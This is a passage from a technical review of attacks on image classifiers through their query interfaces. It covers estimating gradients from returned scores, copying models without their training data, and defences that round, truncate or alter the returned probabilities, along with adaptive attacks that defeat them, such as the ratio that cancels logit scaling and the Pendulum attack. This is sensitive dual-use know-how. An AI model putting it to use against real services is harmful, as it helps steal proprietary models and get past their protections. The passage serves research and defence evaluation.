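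Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks, including attacks that use only labels, on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. They define the margin loss on the probabilities, without a logarithm. The best score-based attack in their comparison was MCG, which also uses a surrogate, a separate model that the attacker can inspect. They found that attacks with a surrogate used queries more efficiently. The efficiency of these attacks therefore does not come from the scores alone.

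Gradient estimation is still used. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes score-based attacks as typically minimising a margin loss by zeroth-order optimisation within a fixed number of queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a simplified demonstration that estimates the victim model's gradient from 8 queries per step while a generative model redraws the sample. This attack fooled the victim in 10% of runs, because each redraw pulled the sample back towards its original class.

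Recent attacks on ImageNet models use far fewer queries than ZOO, but the attacks differ too much to compare the counts directly. *STROKE* (2026) reports high success against ResNet-50 within a few thousand queries. It is a patch attack limited to about 1% or 2% of the image's area, whereas the earlier attacks make faint changes across the whole image. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports higher success than MCG on ImageNet models but uses more queries.

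The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the victim model and the image. Zheng and colleagues found that newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and that images far from a decision boundary took more queries. A query count measured on ResNet-50 may therefore be too low for a newer model.

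## Experiments on copying a model

The data-free copying attack of Truong and colleagues is a better test of logit recovery than the attacks that fool a classifier, because the additive constant does not cancel in its loss. They ran the attack with and without the step that removes the constant.

### How the attack works

The attacker starts with an untrained student and an untrained generator, which turns lists of random numbers into images, and alternates between training the two. They first adjust the generator so that its images increase the ℓ1 distance between the student's logits and the victim's recovered logits, using queries to estimate the victim's part of the gradient. They then generate new images and adjust the student to reduce that distance. As the student learns to match the victim on one kind of image, the generator starts to produce images on which they still differ.

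Truong and colleagues used one random direction per gradient estimate, a step of 0.001 and batches of 256 images. Each round consisted of one generator update and five student updates and took 1,792 queries. They allowed 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, enough for about 11,200 rounds, and 2 million for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs sorted by digit. The CIFAR-10 budget is 400 times the number of training images, a ratio that *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) also lists.

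The victim was a ResNet-34-8x, a 34-layer image network, and the student was an 18-layer network of the same family. The generator had only three convolutional layers. The example images Truong and colleagues show from late in the CIFAR-10 attack look nothing like the victim's training photographs.

### With and without centring

The table shows the accuracy of the copies on real test images. The two ℓ1 versions differ only in whether the attacker subtracts the mean from the victim's log-probabilities. The last version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the ℓ1 distance.

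| Model | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Student, ℓ1 distance, mean-centred logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Student, ℓ1 distance, plain log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| Student, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |

On CIFAR-10, centring raised the student's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points. Without centring, the ℓ1 distance did worse than the divergence, so its advantage on this dataset depended on recovering the logits properly. On SVHN, centring added only 0.8 points, and the ℓ1 distance beat the divergence by a wide margin with or without it.

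Truong and colleagues report one number for each setting and don't say how much it varied between runs, so a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The CIFAR-10 difference is much larger, but later runs of the same attack gave quite different results, which makes it less certain.

The budgets also leave out the queries an attacker would use for tuning. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and report that in preliminary experiments, accuracy seemed sensitive to settings such as learning rates. An attacker without test images would have trouble choosing those settings.

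### Why centring mattered more on CIFAR-10

Truong and colleagues do not explain why the large errors of plain log-probabilities did so little harm on SVHN, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

The most likely explanation is that SVHN is easy to copy with almost any images. In a separate test, Truong and colleagues queried the victim models with random noise. The SVHN student reached 84.1% accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 student stayed at 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Kariyappa and colleagues found the same contrast with their own models, with 77.68% on SVHN and 10.00% on CIFAR-10. If the choice of images matters little on SVHN, a badly trained generator lowers the student's accuracy only slightly there.

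Using plain log-probabilities could well train the generator badly, because an error in the additive constant adds to the ℓ1 distance once for every class. Suppose a student's logits are all 0.5 higher than the victim's log-probabilities. With ten classes, the ℓ1 distance is 5, although the two models give identical probabilities. If instead the victim's top two logits differ by 1 and the student swaps them, the student gives the wrong label, but the distance is only 2. A generator trained to increase the distance would favour the first kind of image, from which the student has nothing useful to learn.

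The constant may also vary more for one victim than for the other. If it were nearly the same for every image, the student could learn it by shifting all its logits by a fixed amount. Truong and colleagues report the errors of log-probabilities for three architectures but do not compare the two datasets, so this explanation is untested. They also used the same loss for both networks, so the ablation cannot show whether the constant worsened the results through the generator or through the student. Centring the logits for only one of the two networks would have separated these effects.

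Switching from the ℓ1 distance to the divergence lowered the student's accuracy on SVHN by more than ten points, so the choice of loss matters even on that dataset, and task difficulty alone does not explain the results. The drop may be due to slow learning. When Miura and colleagues ran the divergence version on SVHN, the student's accuracy stayed low until about 500,000 queries and reached about 90% at 1.6 million.

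### How good the gradient estimate has to be

When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign of the gradient estimate at random, the CIFAR-10 student reached only 20% accuracy, compared with 88.1% in the normal attack. The generator still changed at every update, so variety in its images cannot by itself explain the normal attack's accuracy.

They also tested whether more directions would help, by counting the queries the student needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column assumes that each round had the same batch size and number of updates as before.

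| Random directions | Queries to reach 85% | Approximate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
| 3 | 10.02 million | 4,300 |
| 5 | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 13.80 million | 3,900 |
| 10 | 20.00 million | 4,900 |

Using ten directions instead of one doubled the number of queries but reduced the number of rounds by only about an eighth. The small reduction is not very surprising, since ten directions raise the typical cosine with the true gradient only from 0.02 to 0.06. The numbers also vary without a clear pattern, which suggests that chance affected them considerably.

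Kariyappa and colleagues reached a different conclusion for CIFAR-10, where their attack, given 20 million queries, did better with ten directions than with one or twenty. On SVHN, with a smaller budget, fewer directions worked better. They suggest that harder tasks justify using more queries to estimate the gradient.

### The dispute over MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues developed MAZE at about the same time. It has the same two competing networks but trains both on the divergence between the victim's and the student's probabilities, so the attacker does not recover logits. MAZE also stores the victim's outputs and retrains the student on them. This experience replay uses no extra queries and raised the student's accuracy by 7.3% on average across their datasets.

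Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code for MAZE, so Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the method from its description. On CIFAR-10, their best copy of the target model was about half as accurate as the one Kariyappa and colleagues had reported.

| | Original MAZE | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 victim | 92.26% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 student | 89.85% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 queries | 30 million | 20 million |
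| SVHN victim | 95.25% | 96.2% |
| SVHN student | 94.32% | 91.1% |
| SVHN queries | 30 million | 2 million |

The difference in budget explains only part of the gap. Kariyappa and colleagues report needing around 30 million queries to reach 95% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a budget of 20 million should give a somewhat lower result, but not one as low as 45.6%. The victims also had different architectures, and the original student was a 22-layer Wide Residual Network.

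On SVHN, the reproduction reached 95% of the victim's accuracy with 2 million queries, while the original needed about 5 million. The code therefore probably had no general fault. The divergence alone can't explain the poor result on CIFAR-10, because Truong and colleagues reached 76.7% with the same loss in their attack. Some other setting must have mattered, such as the generator's optimizer, which was plain gradient descent in MAZE and Adam in their attack.

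Neither result disproves the other. The 45.6% shows that another group could not get MAZE working on CIFAR-10 from the published description alone. It is weak evidence that copying from probabilities is inherently worse, and the 89.85% suggests it isn't, although no one else in these experiments came close to that figure with the divergence.

### A partial replication

Miura and colleagues provide the most useful check on the attack by Truong and colleagues. They built on its published code, kept the same architectures and query budgets, and ran each version five times. On CIFAR-10, with a victim of the same accuracy, the ℓ1 version averaged 80.6% accuracy, compared with 88.1% in the original experiments. The divergence version averaged 72.1%, compared with 76.7% originally.

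The ℓ1 distance therefore still outperformed the divergence, but by 8.5 points instead of 11.4. The replication did not include plain log-probabilities, so the evidence for centring itself comes only from the original experiment. The gain of 14.9 points was twice the gap between the two groups' results for the same attack, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The average of 80.6% also somewhat overstates the method's performance because it excludes failed runs. In a few runs the student did not learn at all, so Miura and colleagues stopped any run that was still below 40% after 10 million queries and started again. If one run in five failed, each successful copy would take an average of 22.5 million queries instead of 20 million. An attacker would also need to recognise failed runs, which is harder without the real test images that the researchers had.

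The experiment's main purpose was to compare estimated gradients with exact ones, which the attacker calculated from the explanations the victim returned with its predictions. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 distance.

| Queries | Estimated gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

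With exact gradients, the student learned about as much from 1 million queries as it did from 10 million with estimated gradients. Part of the advantage is that a generator update takes one query per image instead of two, but this saves only one query in seven per round, far too little to explain the difference. With 20 million queries, estimating the gradient lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, or by 4.2 points if the comparison uses the better result that Truong and colleagues reported.

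On SVHN, the attack reached 92.5% with either exact or estimated gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reached 72.1% with either when the attacker used the divergence. Kariyappa and colleagues had similarly found that exact gradients improved MAZE's accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced budgets and by a negligible amount at 30 million queries. The drop in accuracy from estimating the gradient thus seems to depend on the loss function, and in these experiments it was large only for the ℓ1 distance on a difficult dataset.

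Miura and colleagues attribute the divergence result to vanishing gradients, which are too small to train the generator well even when their direction is exact. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. They trained the generator with Adam, which largely compensates for uniformly small gradients, but they trained the student with stochastic gradient descent, which does not. The derivative of the divergence with respect to each of the student's logits is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that class, so the student learns very little about unlikely classes. With the ℓ1 distance, the derivative has the same magnitude for every logit.

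### Replacing the victim's gradient with a second student

Later attacks mostly don't use the victim's gradient, so they don't spend queries estimating it. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan et al., 2023) trains two students and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree. Both students belong to the attacker, so ordinary backpropagation gives the generator's gradient, and updating the generator takes no queries.

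The method relies on the triangle inequality. If S₁ and S₂ are the students' outputs and V is the victim's, then

‖S₁ − S₂‖ ≤ ‖S₁ − V‖ + ‖S₂ − V‖

When the two students' outputs on an image are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the victim's output, and the image is useful for training that student. But the students can also agree because they make the same mistake, and training does not push the generator toward images that would expose it.

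Beetham and colleagues compared the gradients from two students, and the finite-difference estimates, with the gradients an attacker would have with full access to the victim. The two students' gradients were closer on both generated and real images. Finite differences with one random direction are an easy baseline to beat, but the comparison is fair because Truong and colleagues used one direction in their attack.

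### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), generators remain central to data-free extraction. But the way attackers train them has changed, and some attackers now use a generator that someone else has already trained.

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, use the two-student approach and need only the victim's labels. They address fluctuations in the student's accuracy during the attack, which the final accuracy alone does not show. In their run of DisGUIDE, an earlier attack of this type, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real test images cannot tell which of the two copies to keep.

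They blame the generator, whose images change in character whenever its weights change. Their remedy, MetaDFME, keeps one set of generator weights from round to round. In each round, a copy of these weights adapts to the current students in two training steps and then generates the query images. The original weights move only part of the way towards the adapted ones, so the images change more gradually.

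*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) starts with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that already produces realistic pictures, and leaves its weights unchanged. The attacker searches for inputs to the generator that yield pictures for which the victim's prediction is uncertain. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query based on the results of earlier ones. For each picture found, the attacker also queries the victim with slightly different pictures, so that the student learns how the victim's output changes around that picture.

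Neither attack recovers logits or estimates the victim's gradient.

| Attack | Victim's output | Recovers logits | Estimates victim's gradient | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | Yes | Yes | 88.1% with 20 million queries | 95.2% with 2 million |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | No | No | 85.24% with 10 million | 95.66% with 2 million |
| Thesia and Suthar | Probabilities | No | No | 88.5% agreement with 100,000 | 95.1% agreement with 100,000 |

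Agreement is the share of images for which the student and victim predict the same class. When the victim is accurate, agreement is usually within a few percentage points of the student's accuracy, but the two measures are not interchangeable.

Nguyen and colleagues came close to the original result on CIFAR-10 with half the queries and much less information per query. They were slightly lucky with their final figure, since the student averaged 82.95% over the last quarter of the attack. The method does clearly worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the student reached 56.42%, compared with 77.28% for the victim.

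They also ran the attack by Truong and colleagues and got even worse results than the earlier replication. It reached 59.09% on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries and 86.25% on SVHN after 4 million. One difference is that they did not scale the victim's training images to the generator's output range, −1 to 1. They argue that a real attacker would rarely know the victim's exact input range. Leaving the images unscaled probably made the attack harder, though they did not measure the effect separately.

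Thesia and Suthar's results with very few queries require more caution. With 2,000 queries and access to probabilities, they report 58.3% agreement on CIFAR-10 and 65.4% on SVHN. They describe the victim as returning only labels and also report results for that setting, including 83.1% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries. But their search maximises the entropy of the victim's output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A label alone has zero entropy for every picture, so it can't guide the search.

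Their comparison with the attack by Truong and colleagues is also hard to accept. They report that its agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries was 87.8% with probabilities and 85.2% with labels. But finite differences hardly work on labels, and at the original batch size, 100,000 queries allow only 56 rounds. Miura and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 33.6% after 1 million queries. The baseline must have used very different settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many queries the newer attack saves.

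Attacks that use a pre-trained generator are "data-free" only in a loose sense, because the attacker has no images from the victim's task but benefits from what the generator learned from other pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the attacker creates pictures with Stable Diffusion from text prompts, sends each to the victim once and trains the student on the labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* claims the first successful data-free attacks with fewer than 40,000 queries.

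*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) still uses finite differences, but without a generator. The method starts with a smooth random image, chooses a class and repeatedly changes the image to raise the victim's log-probability for that class, stopping at a set confidence or number of steps. To save queries, it draws the random directions as patterns of 4 by 4 pixels and enlarges them to the size of the image, so the search for a colour image covers 48 dimensions instead of 3,072. Once the victim's confidence reaches 0.5, it switches to patterns of 8 by 8.

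The student then learns from the finished images by minimising the squared difference between its logits and the victim's. Training runs for 200 epochs, and in each epoch the attacker queries the victim with a newly altered version of every image, so each image requires another 200 queries after its creation. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the victim's logits are available for this stage. If a service returned only probabilities, the attacker could substitute mean-centred logits, but the additive constant would matter again because the squared difference, like the ℓ1 distance, uses each logit separately.

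## Experiments in which the victim's scores are rounded, truncated or altered

In the attacks described so far, the victim nearly always returned every probability at full precision. A service can try to hinder attackers by returning fewer decimals, reporting fewer classes or altering the scores. Researchers have tested all three defenses, mostly against attacks that try to fool a classifier rather than copy it.

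### Rounded probabilities

Tramèr, Zhang and Juels tested rounding on much simpler models than image networks. Some of their victims were softmax regressions, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the input values. The attacker treats every returned probability as an equation in the unknown weights and solves for them. With two classes, log(p/(1 − p)) equals the weighted sum, so the attacker recovers the logit directly from the probability. Rounding to five or four decimals did not affect the copied models. At three and two decimals the copies got worse, but they remained far better than copies trained on labels alone. Some decision trees were more sensitive, because the attacker used the exact confidence value to distinguish one leaf from another, and rounding can give several leaves the same value.

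Finite differences may not tolerate rounding to three decimals, even though solving for weights does. An attacker who solves for weights can choose inputs that are far apart, so that the probabilities differ by much more than the rounding unit. A finite difference compares two nearly identical inputs, whose probabilities may differ by less than that unit.

Services may round the input as well. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) converted every picture to 8 bits per colour value, as in an ordinary image file, before passing it to the victim. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are 0.0039 apart, so ZOO's step of 0.0001 would disappear. On an undefended ImageNet network with an initial accuracy of 77.11%, 2,500 queries of a random search called Square reduced accuracy to 9.25%. With the same number of queries, NES, which estimates gradients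 from random directions, reduced it only to 64.93%. Input rounding may have contributed to the difference, but there was no comparison run without it, and NES generally needs more queries than Square.

### Saturated outputs from distilled networks

Defensive distillation has the effect of extreme rounding, even though the service does not round its scores. The owner trains a teacher network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the teacher's probabilities as labels. After training, the owner sets the temperature back to 1. The second network's logits grew large during training because they were divided by T, so without that division the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class.

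Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the target's by 7 after both are divided by T. If T is 5, the undivided logits differ by 35, and the target's probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which a 32-bit float can represent. If T is 100, they differ by 700, and the target's probability is about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which a 32-bit float stores as zero.

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* shows how this affects log-probabilities. Attacks that used the margin loss on logits broke distilled networks almost every time. When log-probabilities replaced the logits, the loss started at infinity and then settled at a positive value, which means the attack failed. Adding a small constant to each probability made the loss finite but could not restore the lost information.

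The attackers therefore also added random noise to a copy of the picture at each step, computed the loss for that copy, and used the result to adjust the picture itself. Against a network distilled at temperature 5, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without noise and more than 85% of the time with it. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the improvement to noise letting the attack start from points nearer the edge of the original class. A related possibility is that the network classified the noisy copies less confidently, so its output was no longer saturated.

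Success fell steeply as the temperature rose. The last column shows the results when adversarial examples made on the temperature-5 network were sent to the other networks.

| Victim's distillation temperature | Attacked directly | Examples from the temperature-5 network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 84.4% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 84.4% |
| 70 | 42.2% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 78.8% |

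The text of the paper gives about 35% for direct attacks at temperature 100, not the 26.6% in the table. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/90, which suggests ten pictures with nine target classes each. With so few attempts, chance could explain a gap of eight points, but not the fall from 87% to 27%. The high rates in the last column require a low-temperature version of the victim, which, as the paper acknowledges, attackers usually don't have.

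The paper describes neither a finite-difference step nor a number of queries, so it may test the loss of precision in the output without testing gradient estimation. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* tested ZOO, which uses the same loss with estimated gradients, and found that it succeeded on 99% to 100% of images against distilled networks. A lower temperature, a different number format or a smaller constant inside the logarithm could explain the conflict. Distillation evidently does not protect a network reliably, even from attackers who see only probabilities.

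### Fewer classes, or only a label

Ilyas and colleagues attacked a victim that reported only its top classes by starting from a picture that already belonged to the target class. They moved it gradually towards the original picture, using estimated gradients to keep the target class on the list. When the victim reported only the top class, this took about four times as many queries as the attack that used all the probabilities.

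When the victim returned only a label, the attacker had to build a score from labels. To do this, the attacker sent many randomly altered copies of the picture and measured how consistently the target label came back. This measure changes gradually, so it can replace the missing probability in a finite difference. But each value takes many queries, which helps explain why the label-only attack needed more than two hundred times as many queries overall.

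Having only labels seems to hinder model copying much less. Nguyen and colleagues' attack did not estimate the victim's gradient, so losing the probabilities mattered less.

### Four ways of altering the scores

A service can also return a complete list of false probabilities. Taking logarithms still inverts the softmax, but the recovered logits are no longer the network's own. Several proposed defences use this idea, and four of them show the main variants.

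Output randomization adds independent, normally distributed noise to each probability. In the panda photograph, the sloth has a probability of 0.0024. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the reported value for the sloth is negative about 41% of the time, and a negative number has no logarithm. The gibbon's true probability is 0.047, so its reported value is almost always positive, but the noise's standard deviation is still about a fifth of the true value. Taking logarithms is therefore a weakness here, because it magnifies the noise on small probabilities just as it magnifies rounding errors.

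AAA, the defence of Chen and colleagues, changes the margin between the top two logits without using randomness. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. In the simpler version, it reflects each margin about the middle of its interval:

reported margin = 2 × midpoint − true margin

Between 0 and 6, margins are reflected about the midpoint, 3, so a true margin of 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 5. An attacker who brings the picture closer to a wrong label therefore sees the margin rise and concludes that the change was a mistake. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the reflection with a smooth wave so that the reported margin does not jump between intervals. In both versions, the service adjusts the logits numerically to approach both the desired margin and a well-calibrated confidence.

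*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query, which is equivalent to changing the softmax temperature every time. This ruins a naive finite difference, although a fixed temperature would do the attacker little harm. If m lies between 0.5 and 10, the panda's margin of 3 over the gibbon can appear as anything from 1.5 to 30. Two queries with the same picture give margins that differ by 9.5 on average, far more than any small step in the input could change the margin.

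The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the service's full access to its own network to compute how the logits change with each pixel value. It then searches for probabilities whose margin would appear to have a different gradient. The absolute changes to the probabilities can sum to at most 0.5. For the panda, this would allow a drop from 0.95 to 0.70, with the 0.25 spread over other classes. Repeating a query returns the same answer. To make the search feasible, the method assumes that the altered logits change with the picture in nearly the same way as the true ones, because the two sets of probabilities are close. This assumption may fail, since functions with similar values can have very different gradients.

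### How far attack success fell

The gradient confusion experiments compare several defences on the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Bandit is the gradient estimator from *Prior Convictions*, SignHunter estimates only the gradient's signs, and BruSLe searches for a few pixels to replace. The limit in brackets applies either to the change in each colour value or to the length of the whole change. The noise column covers noise added to the logits, which is related to output randomization but not the same.

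| Attack | No defence | Noise on logits | AAA-sine | Logit scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (each value) | 98.0% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Bandit (length) | 82.7% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Square (each value) | 99.4% | 64.1% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Square (length) | 87.8% | 21.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| SignHunter (each value) | 99.0% | 38.8% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
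| BruSLe (few pixels) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

All the defences reduced the success of these attacks, often by a large amount. Gradient confusion did best in five of the six rows. But on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet model with a newer architecture, AAA-sine did better against Square, which succeeded in 26.7% of cases, compared with 33.8% against gradient confusion. The papers on logit scaling and gradient confusion share an author, so the comparison between those two defences is not independent.

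The limit of 1,000 queries favours the defences. With up to 10,000 queries, *Random Logit Scaling* found that NES still succeeded on 79.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures when m ranged from 0.5 to 10, compared with 99.5% without the defence. Extending the range to 1,000 reduced this only to 73.0%. Bandit's success rate fell from 100% to 25.7% with the narrower range and to 1.6% with the wider one. NES used 30 random directions for each step in these tests, which probably averaged out some of the random scaling and would explain why it did so much better than Bandit.

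Chen and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after an attack. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries of Square reduced the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet-28 from 94.78% to 0.09%. With the simpler version of AAA, accuracy after the attack was 80.59%. After NES, accuracy was 12.24% without the defence and 85.95% with it. These attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 12.75 in the other two sets of experiments.

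The best evidence for output randomization comes from NES attacks on 100 ImageNet images. Their success rate fell from 100% without noise to 73% at a variance of 0.0001 and 2% at a variance of 0.01. ZOO failed at variances of only around 0.000001. Random noise was less effective in later tests on more images. With noise added to the logits, NES still succeeded on 87.4% of CIFAR-10 images, although successful attacks took an average of 1,198 queries instead of 347.

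The success rates for gradient confusion are easier to establish than the reason for them. During an attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient direction visible to the attacker differed from the true one by only 25 to 28 degrees on average. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9, whereas data-free model extraction can work with estimates whose cosine is 0.02. The paper's proof for gradient-estimating attacks relies on the two gradients being more than 90 degrees apart, but its example deviations for ImageNet range from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. The proof also derives only an upper bound on the size of the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and raising that bound does not prove that the attack becomes slower.

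Random search is easier to analyse. For very small steps, the chance of wrongly keeping or rejecting a change is, in theory, at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 16% at 28 degrees. A search that decides correctly five times out of six should still make progress, so something else may also hinder it. For example, the numerical search for false probabilities may return noticeably different answers for neighbouring pictures.

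### What ordinary users receive

AAA, logit scaling and gradient confusion aim to leave the top class unchanged. Logit scaling and gradient confusion, both from 2026, caused no loss of accuracy in tests, and AAA changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Output randomization can change the label when the top two probabilities are close. At a noise variance of 0.0001 it had no noticeable effect on accuracy, but NES still succeeded on 73% of images. At a variance of 0.01, the attack nearly always failed, but two classes whose probabilities differ by 0.1 would swap order about 24% of the time.

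*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* gives an incorrect formula for choosing noise that rarely changes a label. The formula divides the gap between two probabilities by the variance of the noise instead of the standard deviation. For a gap of 0.5 and a 1% chance of a changed label, it permits a variance of 0.107, but the correct value is 0.023. For a gap of 0.1, it permits about 23 times the correct variance.

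Users also want confidence scores that match how often the predictions are right. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences, weighted by group size.

Chen and colleagues found that AAA reduced calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.42% to 4.30% on an ImageNet network. The improvement comes from AAA's use of temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence. A service could use temperature scaling without altering the margins, so the improvement is not a reason to prefer AAA.

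Logit scaling made calibration worse. On a ResNet-18 with 95.53% accuracy, the average calibration error rose from 2.68% to 4.01% when the scaling factor m was between 0.5 and 10, and to 4.48% when m could be as high as 1,000. The last figure is almost the same as the 4.47% calibration error the network would have if it always reported 100% confidence. In the wider range, most values of m are so large that the service returns little more than a label, so users lose nearly as much information as attackers do.

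For gradient confusion, the available measure is the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. It averaged 0.58 over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 exceeds gradient confusion's own limit of 0.5, perhaps because the service rescales the probabilities after the search. It means that 0.29 of the probability has moved from some classes to others, which anyone who uses the confidence to decide whether to trust a prediction would notice. The defence also adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

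### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can repeat a query and average the answers to remove random changes, but each step of the attack then takes as many queries as there are repetitions. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this with the Square attack on CIFAR-10.

| Repetitions | Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | Noise on logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 69.9% |
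| 25 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 84.4% |

The first three rows come from 2,000 pictures and the last three from 1,000, so small differences between them mean little. The rows still clearly show that averaging defeats much of the protection and that scaling resists it better than noise does. Even after 100 repetitions, the average of the panda's scaled margins would typically be off by about 0.8, enough to hide the effect of a small change to the picture.

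For someone who can recover logits, there is a much cheaper way to remove the scaling. Multiplying the logits by m multiplies every difference between log-probabilities by m as well, so m cancels when one difference is divided by another. For the panda photograph, the attacker could compute

(log p_panda − log p_gibbon) / (log p_panda − log p_sloth)

The true logits give 3/6, or 0.5. The differences become 6 and 12 if m is 2, and 21 and 42 if m is 7, so the ratio is 0.5 each time. It reaches zero when the panda and the gibbon tie. An attacker can therefore minimise the ratio by finite differences without repeating any query. The adaptive attack in the paper averages repeated answers and does not use such a ratio, so its success rates may considerably overstate the protection.

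The ratio requires accurate values for very small probabilities. With m up to 10, the sloth's probability can be as low as exp(−60), about 10⁻²⁶. A 32-bit number can store this, but a service that printed six decimals would return zero, so scaling followed by rounding would be a stronger defence than scaling alone. With m up to 1,000, the sloth's probability would stay above zero in 32-bit arithmetic in only about one answer in 60, and the attacker would have to keep querying until one came back. If the service returns the scaled logits, as the paper's threat description assumes, the ratio works for every answer.

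*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* reports that averaging did not help ZOO, even with 100 repetitions and twice as many steps. The finite-difference step was probably too small. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 (a variance of 0.000001), the error in a single log-probability for the gibbon is about 0.02. ZOO divides the difference between two such values by 0.0002, which turns the error into about 150. Averaging 100 answers at each point reduces it to 15, which is still too large if the true slope is around 1. With a step of 0.1, the error would be only 0.15 without any averaging. The experiment therefore rules out keeping a step designed for exact output, but finite differences with a larger step may still work against noise of this size.

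The paper's second argument is that the noise introduces bias. The average of log(p + noise) is lower than log p by about the noise variance divided by 2p², and repeating the query doesn't remove this difference. An attacker can largely avoid it by averaging the reported probabilities before taking the logarithm, because the average approaches the true probability as the number of repetitions grows, and its logarithm approaches the true log-probability.

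Averaging doesn't help against AAA because the answers contain no randomness, but an attacker can exploit the regular pattern of false margins. Chen and colleagues tried searching in the opposite direction and in both directions. With 100 queries, the opposite-direction search reduced the accuracy of a network protected by the simpler version of AAA from 81.36% to 57.31%, while a network protected by AAA-sine kept 76.41%. The researchers argue that such strategies would take real attackers a lot of effort to develop, since attackers don't know which defence a service uses.

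*Random Logit Scaling* introduced the Pendulum attack, which was more effective against AAA-sine. It starts by lowering the margin as usual, switches to raising it after ten consecutive failed attempts, and switches back after ten more. This lets it get past the false peaks. The Pendulum version of Square succeeded on 81.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 45.8% for Square alone, but successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115. AAA-sine therefore increases the number of queries about 25-fold but prevents only a minority of attacks by someone who knows how it works and can make that many queries.

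Gradient confusion has faced only weak tests of this kind. On ViT-B/16, averaging ten answers succeeded in 24.0% of cases and Pendulum in 30.1%, while the ordinary Square attack reached 33.8%. Averaging did poorly because the defence gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so nine of every ten queries were wasted. Neither averaging nor Pendulum uses knowledge of how the service chooses the false probabilities. The ordinary attack's 33.8% is therefore the better estimate of the defence's weakness, and it is close to the 36.2% that averaging achieved against logit scaling on the same network.

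### Attacks that ignore the scores

A defence that always preserves the top class cannot stop an attacker who uses only labels. Chen and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* both acknowledge this, but reply that label-only attacks take thousands of queries, whereas the best score-based attacks take dozens. This argument is reasonable if the service charges for queries or watches for suspicious patterns. It is less convincing when an attacker already needs thousands of queries to overcome the altered scores, as with Pendulum, because switching to labels may then take no more queries.

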